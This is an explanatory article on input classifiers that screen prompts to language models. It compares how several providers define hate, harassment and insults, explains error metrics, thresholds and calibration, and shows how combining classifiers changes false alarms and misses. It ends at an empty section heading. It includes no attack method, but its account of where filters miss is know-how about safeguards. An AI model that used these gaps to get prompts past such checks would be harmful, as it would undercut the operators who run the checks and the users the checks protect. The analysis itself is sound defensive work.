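# Moderating language model inputs with separate classifiers for hate and for other harms

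## What an input classifier does and what it looks for

Many chatbot operators put smaller programs around the language model. One of these, the input classifier, is a model that scores a user's prompt against a content policy before the language model answers. The policy sets out what the operator will not allow, in categories such as hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content.

Some operators run one classifier that gives a single result for all kinds of harm. Others check separately for hate, meaning attacks on people because of a trait such as race, religion or disability, and for harms that do not depend on who the target is. The choice can change how many prompts the service wrongly blocks or lets through, and which users those mistakes affect.

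### The path of a prompt

In *Guardrails on Large Language Models, Part 4*, Anderson asked two systems how to poison someone slowly without their noticing. In Meta's demonstration chatbot BlenderBot 3, the question triggered a filter for sensitive topics, and the chatbot changed the subject with a canned reply. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free service that scores text for developers, gave the question a score between 0 and 1 in each of the seven categories it had at the time. Violence scored 0.58 and hate about 0.00001. Neither reached its threshold, the score above which a category is flagged, so the prompt passed. OpenAI has since replaced that model, but the steps are the same.

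An application's developers decide how it responds to a score. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, gives an example in which an application logs prompts that score up to 0.33, warns the user when the score is between 0.33 and 0.66, and blocks anything higher. The poisoning question would have triggered a warning under those thresholds. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an openly released input classifier and says that a consumer chatbot and a research environment may apply different thresholds to the same scores. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide tells developers to treat scores as signals, not as automatic blocking decisions. It also warns that rules built on the scores may need recalibration because the company keeps upgrading the underlying model.

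On some services, the score measures confidence that the prompt breaks the policy. On others, it measures how severe the content is. A well-calibrated confidence score of 0.58 would mean that 58 of every 100 prompts with that score are violations. GovTech cautions that most models do not give calibrated probabilities by default, so it is risky to read 0.58 as a 58% chance.

The language model answers if the score is low enough, but the service may block the prompt if the score is too high. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains that Amazon's service runs all of the developer's configured checks in parallel. If one of them intervenes, the service returns a preset message and discards the language model's output. On Microsoft's Azure, the developer's program receives an error, which Microsoft says indicates the category that triggered the block. According to Microsoft's *Content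 filtering overview*, if the filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and only an error note inside the response shows this.

Services can also use a classifier to redirect users or conversations. On Anthropic's chatbot Claude, a small classifier scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts, and a banner then points the user to a helpline. Anthropic says that the classifier also flags fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. The company accepts such false alarms because it would rather offer unneeded help than miss someone who needs it, according to its *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*. That is sensible when a false alarm only shows a banner that the user can dismiss, but much less so when it blocks a question. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that conversations showing acute distress would go to a slower reasoning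 model. The head of ChatGPT later said, in a statement that Simon Willison reproduced, that OpenAI had begun testing such routing, one message at a time.

A service may also record what the filter finds without acting on it. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect" mode that does this, so that developers can look for mistakes before users encounter them.

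A block by an input classifier is different from a refusal by the language model, though the two may look identical to a user who reads "I can't help with that". Developers train language models to decline some requests, and that behaviour is stored in the model's own parameters. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* explains that the company's earlier training taught models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the prompt. For GPT-5, the company instead rewarded helpful answers and penalised ones that broke its policies, which lets the model answer part of a doubtful question. An operator can change a classifier's threshold without changing the language model, but changing a trained refusal requires more training.

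A third kind of check runs on the output, after the language model has written its answer, and often uses similar tools. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) gave its checking models two nearly identical instructions, one for assessing the user's last message and the other for assessing the chatbot's. Output checks can go wrong in ways that input checks cannot. For example, OpenAI notes that a polite refusal may trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject.

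### Hate, harassment and other harms

A protected characteristic is a trait that a law or policy singles out for protection. The UK's *Equality Act 2010* has nine: race, sex, sexual orientation, religion or belief, disability, age, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage or civil partnership. Most definitions cover majorities as well as minorities. Race covers any colour, nationality or ethnic origin. Religion includes having no religion, and sex means being a man or a woman. Disability is an exception, since treating disabled people more favourably does not count as discrimination against everyone else.

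That Act governs how employers, schools and service providers treat people, and Parliament did not write it as a moderation policy. Parliament used a shorter list when it legislated on online content. Part 3 of the Online Safety Act 2023, which covers regulated user-to-user and search services, lists six characteristics in its rules on abuse and hatred that may harm children, leaving out age, marriage and pregnancy. Operators choose their own lists (OpenAI's includes caste and omits age), so what counts as hate on one service may not on another.

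The hate category covers attacks on people because of a protected characteristic, such as "Write a post saying that Catholics are all stupid". "Write a text telling my neighbour Paul that he's a pathetic loser" is harassment, since it attacks Paul rather than a group. "How do I leave a shop without paying?" attacks nobody, but many policies forbid it too. The last two fall under general harm categories, which do not depend on a protected characteristic. OpenAI's *Moderations* reference page classes hateful content about chess players as harassment, because playing chess is not a protected trait. The Equality Act defines harassment more narrowly. It must relate to a protected characteristic or involve conduct of a sexual nature, so the message to Paul would probably not qualify.

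The categories overlap, so a single input can violate several of them. "Write a note telling the families at the mosque that they'll get hurt if they stay" is hate, because it targets people for their religion, and violence, because it threatens them. Under OpenAI's definitions it is also harassment, a category that covers harassing language towards any target. Telling Paul that deaf people like him are useless attacks both him and a group. Careful wording of the policy can't eliminate these co-occurring violations, because hate concerns why someone is a target, while violence concerns what the text threatens or depicts.

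Some prompts share the vocabulary of hateful ones but break no rule. A history student might ask, "Why did English law once bar Catholics from public office?" The question names a religious group and a hostile act towards it, so a classifier that has learned to react to such words will flag it.

### Four designs

The simplest input classifier labels a prompt safe or unsafe without giving a reason. A second design uses one shared model with several output heads. Each head is a small final layer that produces the score for one category, and the heads share most of the computation and most of what the model has learned about language. A third design uses separate models. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers running at the same time, each detecting specific types of harm. A fourth design is a policy-reading model, a language model that receives the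 policy as text and answers whether the prompt breaks it.

The fourth differs from the others in that it reads the written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that an ordinary classifier is not given the policy and has to infer the rule from thousands of labelled examples, by learning what the unsafe ones have in common. A new rule therefore requires new labels and new training, a limitation that *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) also stresses. With a policy-reading model, the operator edits the policy text instead. Such a model is slower and needs more computing power, and OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. In some areas, the company uses a small classifier to pick out material that the slower model then reviews.

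Real products don't fit neatly into the four types. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a model whose final verdict looks like a single safe/unsafe output but comes from applying fixed rules to several predictions, including the category of harm. OpenAI's endpoint likewise flags a prompt if any category is flagged.

### Counting errors

In this invented example, a service receives 1,000 prompts, of which 900 are acceptable and 100 violate its policy. To keep the arithmetic simple, each violating prompt falls into only one prohibited category, and each false alarm raises only one flag.

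| Category | Violating prompts | Caught | Missed | Acceptable prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 20 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| General harm | 80 | 72 | 8 | 33 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 20 | 45 |

The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable prompts that the classifier wrongly flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Such errors are called over-moderation. The false-negative rate is the share of violating prompts that it misses, here 20 of 100, or 20%. These errors are called under-moderation. Recall is the share of violating prompts that it catches, which is 80%. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, which is 80 of 125, or 64%.

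Accuracy, the share of all prompts judged correctly, is 93.5%, but a classifier that flags nothing would score 90%. Google's machine learning course advises against using accuracy for unbalanced data like this. GovTech's guidance wrongly suggests that a filter with 95% accuracy makes the whole system at least 95% safe, since by the same reasoning a filter that flags nothing would make this service 90% safe.

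Precision also depends on how common violations are. When nearly all prompts are acceptable, even a small false-positive rate produces a large share of the flags, so precision figures from different test sets are hard to compare. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports one classifier's results on several sets. On ToxicChat, a collection of real queries to a chatbot, the classifier had a false-positive rate of 5.3% and a precision of 57%. On AEGIS2.0, its false-positive rate was much higher, at 40%, but so was its precision, at 73%. These figures imply that about 7% of the ToxicChat prompts were violations, compared with about 54% of the AEGIS2.0 prompts.

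F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). For the whole table, it is 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 ÷ 1.44, or 0.71. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a classifier cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything.

F1 can be averaged across several categories in two ways. Micro-averaged F1 pools the counts first and again gives 0.71. Macro-averaged F1 is the mean of the separate F1 scores for each category. For hate, precision and recall are both 8 out of 20, so F1 is 0.40. For general harm F1 is 0.78, which makes the macro average 0.59. The micro average obscures the low score on hate because hate makes up only a fifth of the violations. The macro average is a better measure of whether a design handles hate well, and the F1 for hate alone is better still.

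All these measures change with the threshold. If the operator lowers it, the classifier might catch 95 of the 100 violations but wrongly flag 180 acceptable prompts, raising recall to 95% and lowering precision to 35%. Plotting precision against recall at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarizes the classifier's performance across all thresholds. A perfect classifier has an AUPRC of 1, while one that scores prompts at random has an AUPRC of roughly the share of violations in the data, which in the table is 0.10 overall but 0.02 for hate. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists AUPRCs of 0.790 for hate, 0.875 for violence and 0.950 for sexual content, from tests run in 2024. The score for hate may be lower because hate is harder to judge, rarer in the test data, or both.

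### Which design, and whose prompts

The choice between the designs depends on which makes fewer errors on the same prompts and on whom those errors affect. The totals in the table don't show who is affected. If 90 of the 900 acceptable prompts mention Muslims and 18 of the 45 false alarms are among them, the overall false-positive rate is still 5%, but the rate is 20% for prompts that mention Muslims and about 3% for the rest.

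Anderson reports that moderation models tend to flag harmless speech about marginalised groups in this way. OpenAI acknowledges that its own model may have this bias. To reduce it, its researchers took sentence templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap either with a group, such as Latinos, which makes the sentence hateful, or with an object, such as a black blanket, which makes it harmless. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples to the training data of an earlier model reduced the bias to some degree and raised its average AUPRC on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. Accuracy and fairness improved together in that case, but an operator who raises the hate threshold to spare harmless prompts about a group will also let through more attacks on it.

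## How product documentation separates hate from other harms

An operator who uses another company's classifier also adopts that company's definition of hate. OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS and Google all have a hate category and publish its definition, as do Mistral, a French AI company, and Hive, an American company that sells moderation models to online platforms. The six disagree about which characteristics are protected, and even more about how to treat insults unrelated to a protected characteristic.

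Jigsaw, a unit of Google, built a seventh service, Perspective API, to score online comments for toxicity. Jigsaw's *How it Works* lists insults and identity attacks among the other things the service can score. Perspective will run until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests after February and will not help users move to another service. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide to the filters on its Gemini models, still links to Perspective. Building on Perspective now makes little sense, but its categories matter for reading older research, much of which used its scores to measure toxicity.

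### The definitions side by side

All six of the other providers include race, religion and sexual orientation in their lists of protected characteristics. Of these lists, only OpenAI's includes caste. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, a guide for app developers, adds age and veteran status. Microsoft adds personal appearance and body size, and Hive's *Text Moderation* adds immigration status. The lists in AWS's *GuardrailContentFilterConfig* and Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* contain only the more common characteristics.

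OpenAI's list of protected groups is closed, whereas Microsoft, AWS, Google and Mistral introduce theirs with phrases like "such as". An open list can cover groups it doesn't name, but a developer can't tell in advance which ones. For example, Microsoft's list doesn't include age, yet Microsoft illustrates medium-severity hate with a text arguing that old people should not be hired.

| Service | Characteristics that count | Insults to unprotected people or groups | Severity reported? | Categories scored independently? |
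|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | Race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability, caste | Harassment | No, confidence only | Separate scores; several flags possible |
| Microsoft Azure AI Content Safety | Race, ethnicity, nationality, gender identity and expression, sexual orientation, religion, appearance and body size, disability (open list) | Hate and fairness, usually at low severity | Yes, from 0 to 7 | Separate severity levels; several labels possible |
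| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | Race, ethnicity, gender, religion, sexual orientation, ability, national origin (open list) | Insults | No, four levels of confidence | Separate confidence levels |
| Google Gemini API | Race, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age, nationality, veteran status, sexual orientation, gender identity (open list) | Harassment | Only through Google's cloud platform | Separate ratings |
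| Mistral moderation service | Race, ethnicity, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability (open list) | No category | No, a score from 0 to 1 | Separate scores |
| Hive text moderation | Race, religion, LGBT+ identity, sex, nationality, immigration status | Bullying | Yes, from 0 to 3 | Yes, explicitly |
| Jigsaw Perspective API | Identity, in general terms | Insult | No, though "severe toxicity" has its own score | Separate scores |

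A filter can be more confident that one sentence is unsafe even when another is more severe. In Google's example, the filter may be more confident that "The robot punched me" is unsafe, though a reader might find "The robot slashed me up" more severe. A filter that uses only confidence scores could therefore block an unmistakable but mild joke about a religious group and allow an ambiguous call to attack it.

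Google's *Safety and content filters*, written for cloud customers, describes a default method that blocks content when either its probability score or its severity score reaches the threshold. This method catches the ambiguous call to violence, but it could also block medical and historical discussions that mention violence, which Google's guidance for app developers gives as examples of content with low probability and high severity. Google leaves all these filters off by default on its current models, so this affects only developers who turn them on.

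Hive states explicitly that each of its output heads classifies content independently. The other services return a separate result for each category and allow several categories to apply at once. AWS gives the example of a statement rated with high confidence for hate, medium for violence, low for insults and none for sexual content. Separate scores may still share mistakes, for instance if one underlying model produces them all and has learned to treat the word "Muslim" as a sign of harm.

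Category definitions can also overlap. Microsoft lists bullying under hate, violence and self-harm. It illustrates self-harm content with a sentence mocking suicides in an identity group, although that sentence would fit the hate category at least as well.

### OpenAI's boundary between hate and harassment

OpenAI limits hate to content that expresses, incites or promotes hate based on one of the eight characteristics in the table, so abusing people for playing chess counts only as harassment. Whether an attack is hate depends on the reason for it. If Maria is a Catholic who plays chess, "Maria is an idiot who can't even castle properly" is harassment, while "Maria is an idiot, like all Catholics" is also hate because it attacks her religion. The classifier may flag the second remark under both categories, since harassment covers any target.

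The hate and harassment categories each have a version for threats. "Someone should break every chess player's fingers" belongs under harassment/threatening, and the same sentence about Catholics belongs under hate/threatening. OpenAI's violence category may apply to both.

OpenAI's list of protected characteristics is closed, so attacks on people for being old, fat, poor or a veteran count as harassment. The rule is less clear about groups that share a protected characteristic but aren't named for it. "Immigrants are vermin" could be an attack on people's nationality, which is on the list, or on their immigration status, which isn't. Hive avoids this question by treating both as sensitive. People also use unprotected labels as code for protected groups. A user who asks for a rant about "the sort of people who live on that estate" may have an ethnic group in mind, and OpenAI's definition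 doesn't specify how much the classifier should infer from the wording.

Many operators block every prompt OpenAI flags, so the boundary between hate and other harms makes no difference to them. It matters when an operator sets different thresholds for the two categories, sends hate to specialist reviewers or publishes figures on hate.

Neither category works on images. If a developer submits an image without text, OpenAI returns a score of 0 for both, even if it is a racist cartoon. OpenAI does score images for violence, self-harm and sexual content.

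### Google's changing use of the same names

In an older version of the Gemini documentation, Google defined harassment as negative or harmful comments about identity or protected attributes, such as abuse of Catholics. Most providers would call this hate. Google defined hate speech as content that is "rude, disrespectful, or profane", which included profanity aimed at no one.

Google's earlier *Safety settings* guide, for the PaLM models that preceded Gemini, used the same two descriptions for categories named "derogatory" and "toxic". Google apparently kept the text when it renamed the categories. If the classifiers worked as described, a developer who relaxed the harassment filter to permit rude banter may instead have relaxed the filter on attacks against protected groups.

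Google has since moved protected attributes to hate speech, but it still defines harassment differently across its current guides. For cloud customers, it limits harassment to comments about "another individual", while for app developers it includes comments about "an individual or identity". In the main Gemini guide, it covers content intended to bully, torment or ridicule, without naming a target. An insult to chess players in general fits the main guide's definition but not the one for cloud customers, and it fits the one for app developers only if playing chess is an identity.

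A sample result suggests that the filter doesn't follow the narrowest wording, which limits harassment to comments about another individual. Google instructed a Gemini model to be as mean as possible and asked it for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. The filter blocked the answer as harassment, with a probability score of 0.72, and gave hate speech a score close to zero. It separated harassment from hate, but it applied the harassment label to an answer that didn't target an individual.

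### One insult under seven definitions

"Fat people are disgusting, and nobody should have to sit beside them" is hate under Microsoft's definition, which lists body size. It might be fairly severe, since Microsoft counts promoting the social avoidance of a group as level 4 out of 7.

Under OpenAI's closed list, the same sentence is harassment. On Amazon's service it is most likely an insult, although the open list means it could also count as hate. Hive's bullying category and Perspective's insult score both cover insults to groups as well as individuals. Under Google's main Gemini guide, the sentence is probably harassment. Google's cloud guide restricts harassment to individuals, so the sentence would be hate speech if body size counts as an aspect of identity, and otherwise would fit no category.

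The sentence is hardest to place under Mistral's categories. Body size is not among the characteristics Mistral names, the sentence contains no threat, and there is no category for ordinary insults. Mistral's list of characteristics is open, but unless the classifier also covers body size, it will not flag the sentence.

Suppose a service blocks hate and only warns users about other abuse. With Microsoft's classifier, the service would block this sentence; with OpenAI's, it would warn the user; and with Mistral's, it may do neither. Switching from Microsoft's classifier to either of the others would also lower the operator's count of hateful prompts, even if users kept sending the same ones. These predictions rest only on the written definitions, and the classifiers may behave differently.

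### Reasons for a separate hate category

Some filters don't separate hate from other harms. IBM's *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails* describes one that covers hate speech, abusive language and profanity, and gives each sentence a single score. An operator who wants to allow swearing has to raise the threshold for everything, which may let some racist abuse through. IBM also offers a more powerful model, Granite Guardian, which treats social bias as a separate type of content.

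Separate categories let an operator relax one filter and keep another strict. Google suggests that a video game developer may want to allow more dangerous content in the dialogue. That developer could still block anything with even a low probability of being hate speech. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains how to choose a filter strength for each category, and Mistral accepts a numerical threshold for each. However, every threshold needs its own test data, and a service may receive too few hateful prompts to set the hate threshold well.

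The freedom an operator gains also depends on what the provider puts in the hate category. Microsoft gives "I hate you" a hate severity of 2. A statement that the speaker dislikes an identity group because its members are "all so aggressive" gets a 3. On the full scale, an operator can block the second statement and allow the first. Microsoft also offers a shorter scale that merges levels 2 and 3, and an operator who uses it must block both statements or neither.

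Hate can also harm more people than a personal insult does. An insult to Paul about his haircut hurts Paul, while a post calling Catholics stupid can affect any Catholic who reads it. Hive accounts for this in its definition, which includes language that might silence people or discourage them from taking part in an online community. Prompts can contribute to this harm, because a user who asks for a hateful post probably means to publish it, although a user who is only venting has no audience except a machine. But hate isn't always more harmful than other abuse. Months of abuse aimed at one person can do more damage than a stereotype about millions, so a separate category for hate doesn't by itself justify a stricter threshold.

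Some operators also have legal reasons to classify hate separately. The child-protection rules in the UK's Online Safety Act specifically cover abuse based on six characteristics, and a general toxicity score can't identify such abuse. A hate flag comes closer, but no provider designed its list to match the Act. Microsoft's category also includes body size, which is not one of the six, and insults unrelated to any group, so an operator would still have to check why each input was flagged.

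Finally, a separate score makes auditing easier. OpenAI recommends using the category results in logs, audit trails and human review queues, which can help an operator measure how much hate its filter misses. This works only if the service returns results by category. When Mistral blocks a prompt, the response contains scores and thresholds for each category, while the sample error in Google's main Gemini guide contains only "safety violations (harmful content)". Even a separate hate score doesn't record which group the prompt was about. To find out whether the filter wrongly blocks more prompts about Muslims than about Christians, the operator has to add its own group labels.

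### Objections to a separate category

Google's list of protected groups includes veterans and Microsoft's includes fat people, and neither company's guide explains why. The list determines who gets the protection, so critics can fairly ask why a software company should decide. Defenders can reply that an operator with one category for all abuse still has to decide what counts as abuse, and that a published list at least lets people see and challenge the decision. This is a good defence of OpenAI's closed list but a weaker one of an open list, because part of the decision remains unpublished, in the training data or in the provider's instructions to the people who label it.

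A related complaint is that the category protects people unequally. Someone mocked for being fat may be just as miserable as someone mocked for being deaf. An operator can address this by giving hate and harassment the same threshold and response while still recording them separately. OpenAI, AWS and Hive make this possible, but Mistral has no category for ordinary insults, so a developer who relies on its classifier alone would leave some people unprotected from them.

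The hate category itself can also treat groups unequally. Hive says its hate classifier targets hate speech against minorities and protected groups. It says slurs and demeaning terms for white people also count, but does not extend this to milder prejudice such as stereotypes. OpenAI's definition names characteristics instead of groups, so it covers hatred of men or white people on the same terms as hatred of women or black people.

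The documentation gives the most support to the objection that hate categories catch lawful speech. Hive places "homosexuality is a sin" at level 2 out of 3. Many people believe this as religious doctrine, and in many countries they may lawfully write it. AWS includes language that "criticizes" a group on the basis of identity, which is broad enough to cover a serious argument about a religious practice.

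Filters can also flag people who defend a group. Microsoft's severity 2 for hate includes positive descriptions of identity groups and efforts to protect them, as well as statements members make about their own group without hostile intent. Hive assigns level 1 to statements that rebut negative stereotypes, and level 2 to criticism of a slur if the writer spells out the slur. These rules would affect the groups the category is meant to protect, since their members have the most reason to discuss these subjects.

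The standard reply is that providers grade severity so that operators can ignore the lower levels. An operator that blocks only Hive's level 3 would allow every Hive example in the last two paragraphs. On Microsoft's service, the low setting would block people for defending minorities, but the medium setting would not. A single filter for all abuse could make the same mistakes, and they would be harder to notice because the results would not show that hate was the reason. The objection is therefore strong against low thresholds and vague definitions, but weaker against having a separate category. It is stronger against services that report only confidence, because a classifier can be very confident that a mild religious opinion meets a broad definition of hate.

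### Limits of the documentation

Providers define what they want their classifiers to catch, but their own pages contain few test results showing how often the classifiers catch it, so error rates have to come from outside audits. Mistral reports precision between 0.8 and 1.0 and recall between 0.7 and 1.0 on its internal test set, without separate figures for each category. Its classifier could therefore miss anywhere from none to three in ten of the hateful texts in that set. Microsoft lists eight languages in which it trained and tested its text models, including English, German and Japanese, and warns that accuracy may vary in others, but doesn't say by how much.

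The pages contain even less about internal design. A list of separate scores could come from one model with several output heads, from separate models, or from a model that reads a policy. Hive describes its classifier as multi-headed. Microsoft refers to "neural multiclass classification models", which usually means models that choose one label out of several, but its service can give a text more than one label. Microsoft may use a separate model for each category to choose among severity levels, but its description doesn't confirm this. OpenAI's researchers published the design of a classifier in 2022, but the company has since replaced that classifier.

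Documentation can also contain mistakes. Microsoft describes the low threshold as the "least restrictive setting" and the high threshold as the most restrictive, but its explanation of the settings shows the reverse. The low threshold flags content of low severity and above, while the high threshold flags only the most severe content. A developer who relied on the label and chose "low" for a lenient filter would get the strictest one, which flags people for speaking up for a minority.

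## Theory: how several classifiers combine into one decision

A service that scores a prompt in several categories has to give the user one response. The simplest method is the any-flag rule, which treats a prompt as unsafe if at least one category reaches its threshold. If different categories call for different responses, the service also needs a priority rule to choose between them. An operator can choose both rules badly even when every classifier is good.

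### The any-flag rule

Suppose an operator runs four input classifiers, for hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content, and each wrongly flags 100 out of 10,000 acceptable prompts. If all four flag the same 100, the any-flag rule blocks 100 acceptable prompts, a combined false-positive rate of 1%. If no two classifiers flag the same acceptable prompt, the rule blocks 400, or 4%. The combined rate is always at least the highest single rate and at most the sum of the rates, an upper limit known as the union bound.

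If the four classifiers each have a 1% false-positive rate and make their mistakes independently, an acceptable prompt passes all of them with probability 0.99⁴, or 96.06%. The combined false-positive rate is therefore 3.94%, just below the upper limit of 4%, because rare, unrelated errors seldom coincide. To keep the combined rate at 1%, each classifier must pass 99.75% of acceptable prompts (the fourth root of 0.99), which is a false-positive rate of about 0.25%. With ten classifiers, each one's rate must be about 0.1%.

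Real classifiers probably share more of their mistakes than this, especially if they are output heads on one model. Shared mistakes lower the combined rate, but they can also concentrate the false alarms on certain kinds of prompt, including prompts about certain groups. An operator therefore can't calculate the combined rate from the single rates and has to run all the classifiers on the same acceptable prompts, then count how many prompts get at least one flag.

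The rule also changes what counts as a mistake. If the hate classifier flags a threat against a neighbour that is unrelated to any protected characteristic, the hate flag is wrong, but the prompt still breaks the policy. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) count such a flag as correct when they compare services on a safe/unsafe test in *Llama Guard*, which describes an input classifier from Meta. That is reasonable for a service with only one response, but too generous for one that responds differently to hate and to threats.

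The same arithmetic explains the gain in recall. Threats against families at a mosque, for example, are hate, violence and harassment. If the hate classifier catches 70% of them, the violence classifier 80% and the harassment classifier 60%, and their misses are independent, all three miss 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 2.4%, so combined recall is 97.6%. If the classifiers tend to miss the same prompts, combined recall may be no higher than the violence classifier's 80%.

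The any-flag rule improves recall much less for prompts that break only one rule. If the violence classifier catches 80% of ordinary threats and three other classifiers each flag 1% of them by accident, recall rises from 80% to 80.6%. The any-flag rule therefore mainly helps catch prompts that break several rules at once, but it increases the risk of a false alarm for every acceptable prompt.

An operator can also require two classifiers to agree, as radiologists can when they combine two scans. Radiopaedia's *Sensitivity and specificity of multiple tests* gives the combined sensitivity (the medical term for recall) of two independent tests as the product of their individual sensitivities. Two independent classifiers that each have 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would together have 64% recall and a 0.01% false-positive rate. Requiring agreement is sensible when both classifiers look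 for the same violation, but not when they look for unrelated harms. A service that acted only on prompts flagged for both hate and self-harm would let through nearly all hateful prompts and nearly all self-harm prompts.

Some policies need both "and" and "or" rules. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (Son, Baek and colleagues, 2022) describes a children's platform that removes an image if it shows a child and either a weapon or physical violence.

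### When violations are rare

Precision falls when violations are rare, as they were in OpenAI's traffic. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the moderation model OpenAI built in 2022. In a random sample of the company's traffic, about 3.4% of texts had at least one undesired label. Hate made up 0.17%, self-harm 0.09% and hateful threats 0.03%.

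These figures are old, and OpenAI's traffic has surely changed since, so they are useful only as an illustration. They are also rough, because the experiment drew about 6,000 random samples, so 0.03% is probably two texts. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure for hateful threats, 0.017%. The eight category shares add up to 3.30%, so by the union bound, the share of texts with any label can't exceed 3.30% unless some texts had labels outside the eight.

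Suppose that one million prompts arrive in these proportions, and that each flag has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

| Flag | Violating prompts | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any undesired content | 34,000 | 30,600 | 9,660 | 76% |
| Hate | 1,700 | 1,530 | 9,983 | 13% |
| Self-harm | 900 | 810 | 9,991 | 7.5% |
| Hateful threats | 300 | 270 | 9,997 | 2.6% |

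Only one in 38 hateful-threat flags is correct. For half of them to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.027%. With the lower figure of 0.017%, precision drops to 1.5%.

In practice, the wrong flags would be spread unevenly over the traffic, with many on hateful prompts that contain no threat or on threats that have nothing to do with a protected characteristic. The service may want to block those prompts anyway. The low precision matters more to an operator that suspends accounts over hateful threats or reports them to the police.

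The first row assumes the whole system has a false-positive rate of 1%. If the operator instead runs four independent classifiers at 1% each and applies the any-flag rule, the combined rate rises to 3.94%, which produces about 38,000 false alarms. With recall still at 90%, precision falls from 76% to 45%.

Stricter thresholds would help, but some classifiers can't use them effectively. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a model that reasons before it gives a verdict. 99.8% of its scores were almost exactly 0 or 1, which left very few intermediate scores for a threshold to separate. When the researchers limited its false-positive rate to 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall, and a limit of 0.25% would be even harder to meet.

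Checking flagged prompts again with a slower model, as OpenAI does in some areas, is often more practical. If the slower model confirmed 90% of the real hateful threats in the table and 5% of the wrong flags, 243 of the remaining 743 flags would be correct, or 33%. Recall would fall to 81%. The slower model would process only about 10,000 of the million prompts. This calculation assumes that the second model doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the first, which is doubtful if both were trained on similar data.

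### Taking the highest score

Some operators want a single score for each prompt. Inan and colleagues use the highest category score, so a prompt with 0.58 for violence and 0.10 for hate gets 0.58 overall. When all categories share one threshold, this is equivalent to the any-flag rule, because the highest score reaches the threshold exactly when at least one score does.

The two methods can disagree when the classifiers have different thresholds. Suppose the threshold is 0.4 for hate and 0.7 for violence, and a prompt scores 0.45 for hate and 0.60 for violence. The any-flag rule flags it as hate. An operator that checks only the highest score compares 0.60 with the violence threshold and lets the prompt through.

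Scores are comparable across categories only if the same number means the same thing in each. Son and colleagues warn that it often doesn't, and that a score of 0.42 might be high enough to act on in one category but not in another. The usual test of calibration groups predictions by confidence, measures the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averages the gaps. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran this test on nine openly available moderation models in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. On prompts, even the best model, WildGuard, had an average gap of 14.4 percentage points, with 4.4 points on one test set and 33.8 on another.

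Liu and colleagues tested only safe/unsafe verdicts, so their evidence on separate categories is indirect. But if one model's confidence is nearly right on some collections of prompts and badly wrong on others, an operator has little reason to assume that a score of 0.8 for hate is as reliable as a score of 0.8 for self-harm. Choosing a more accurate classifier doesn't necessarily help. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that WildGuard and the newer Qwen3Guard were among the best at separating safe from unsafe content, yet their confidence was less reliable than that of the lesser-known LLaDA-Guard.

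Scores from separate models are even harder to compare. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models on the same items, about half of them harmful. All six were overconfident. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. If an operator used Llama for hate and OLMo for violence and then took the higher score, the system would label inputs as hate far too often.

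Hu also tested temperature scaling, a correction that takes little computation. It converts each score p into log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), divides by a fixed number called the temperature, and converts the result back into a score. A temperature above 1 pulls overconfident scores towards 0.5. Fitting one temperature per model reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

The correction preserves the order of a single classifier's scores, but it can change which category has the highest score. Take a prompt with raw scores of 0.95 for hate and 0.90 for violence. If the hate classifier is very overconfident and needs a temperature of 3, its score becomes 0.73. If the violence classifier needs only 1.5, its score becomes 0.81, and violence is now the highest.

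A score also depends on how common violations were in the data used to calibrate it. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved a formula for adjusting a probability when that share changes. Suppose a hate classifier is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the prompts are hateful, and it gives a prompt 0.9. In traffic with 0.17% hate, the true probability is 1.5%. A score of 0.9 from a violence classifier calibrated in the same way would mean 4.2%, because violence made up 0.48% of OpenAI's sample. Elkan's adjustment assumes that hateful prompts in the traffic resemble those in the test set, which is doubtful when many test sets consist of short social media posts.

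Even with perfect calibration, the highest score can understate the probability that a prompt breaks at least one rule. If three categories each have a probability of 0.3, the chance of at least one violation could be anything from 0.3 to 0.9. If the three are independent, it is about 0.66. In that case, an operator who applies a threshold of 0.5 to the highest score would pass the prompt even though it more likely than not breaks the policy.

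### Thresholds from the cost of errors

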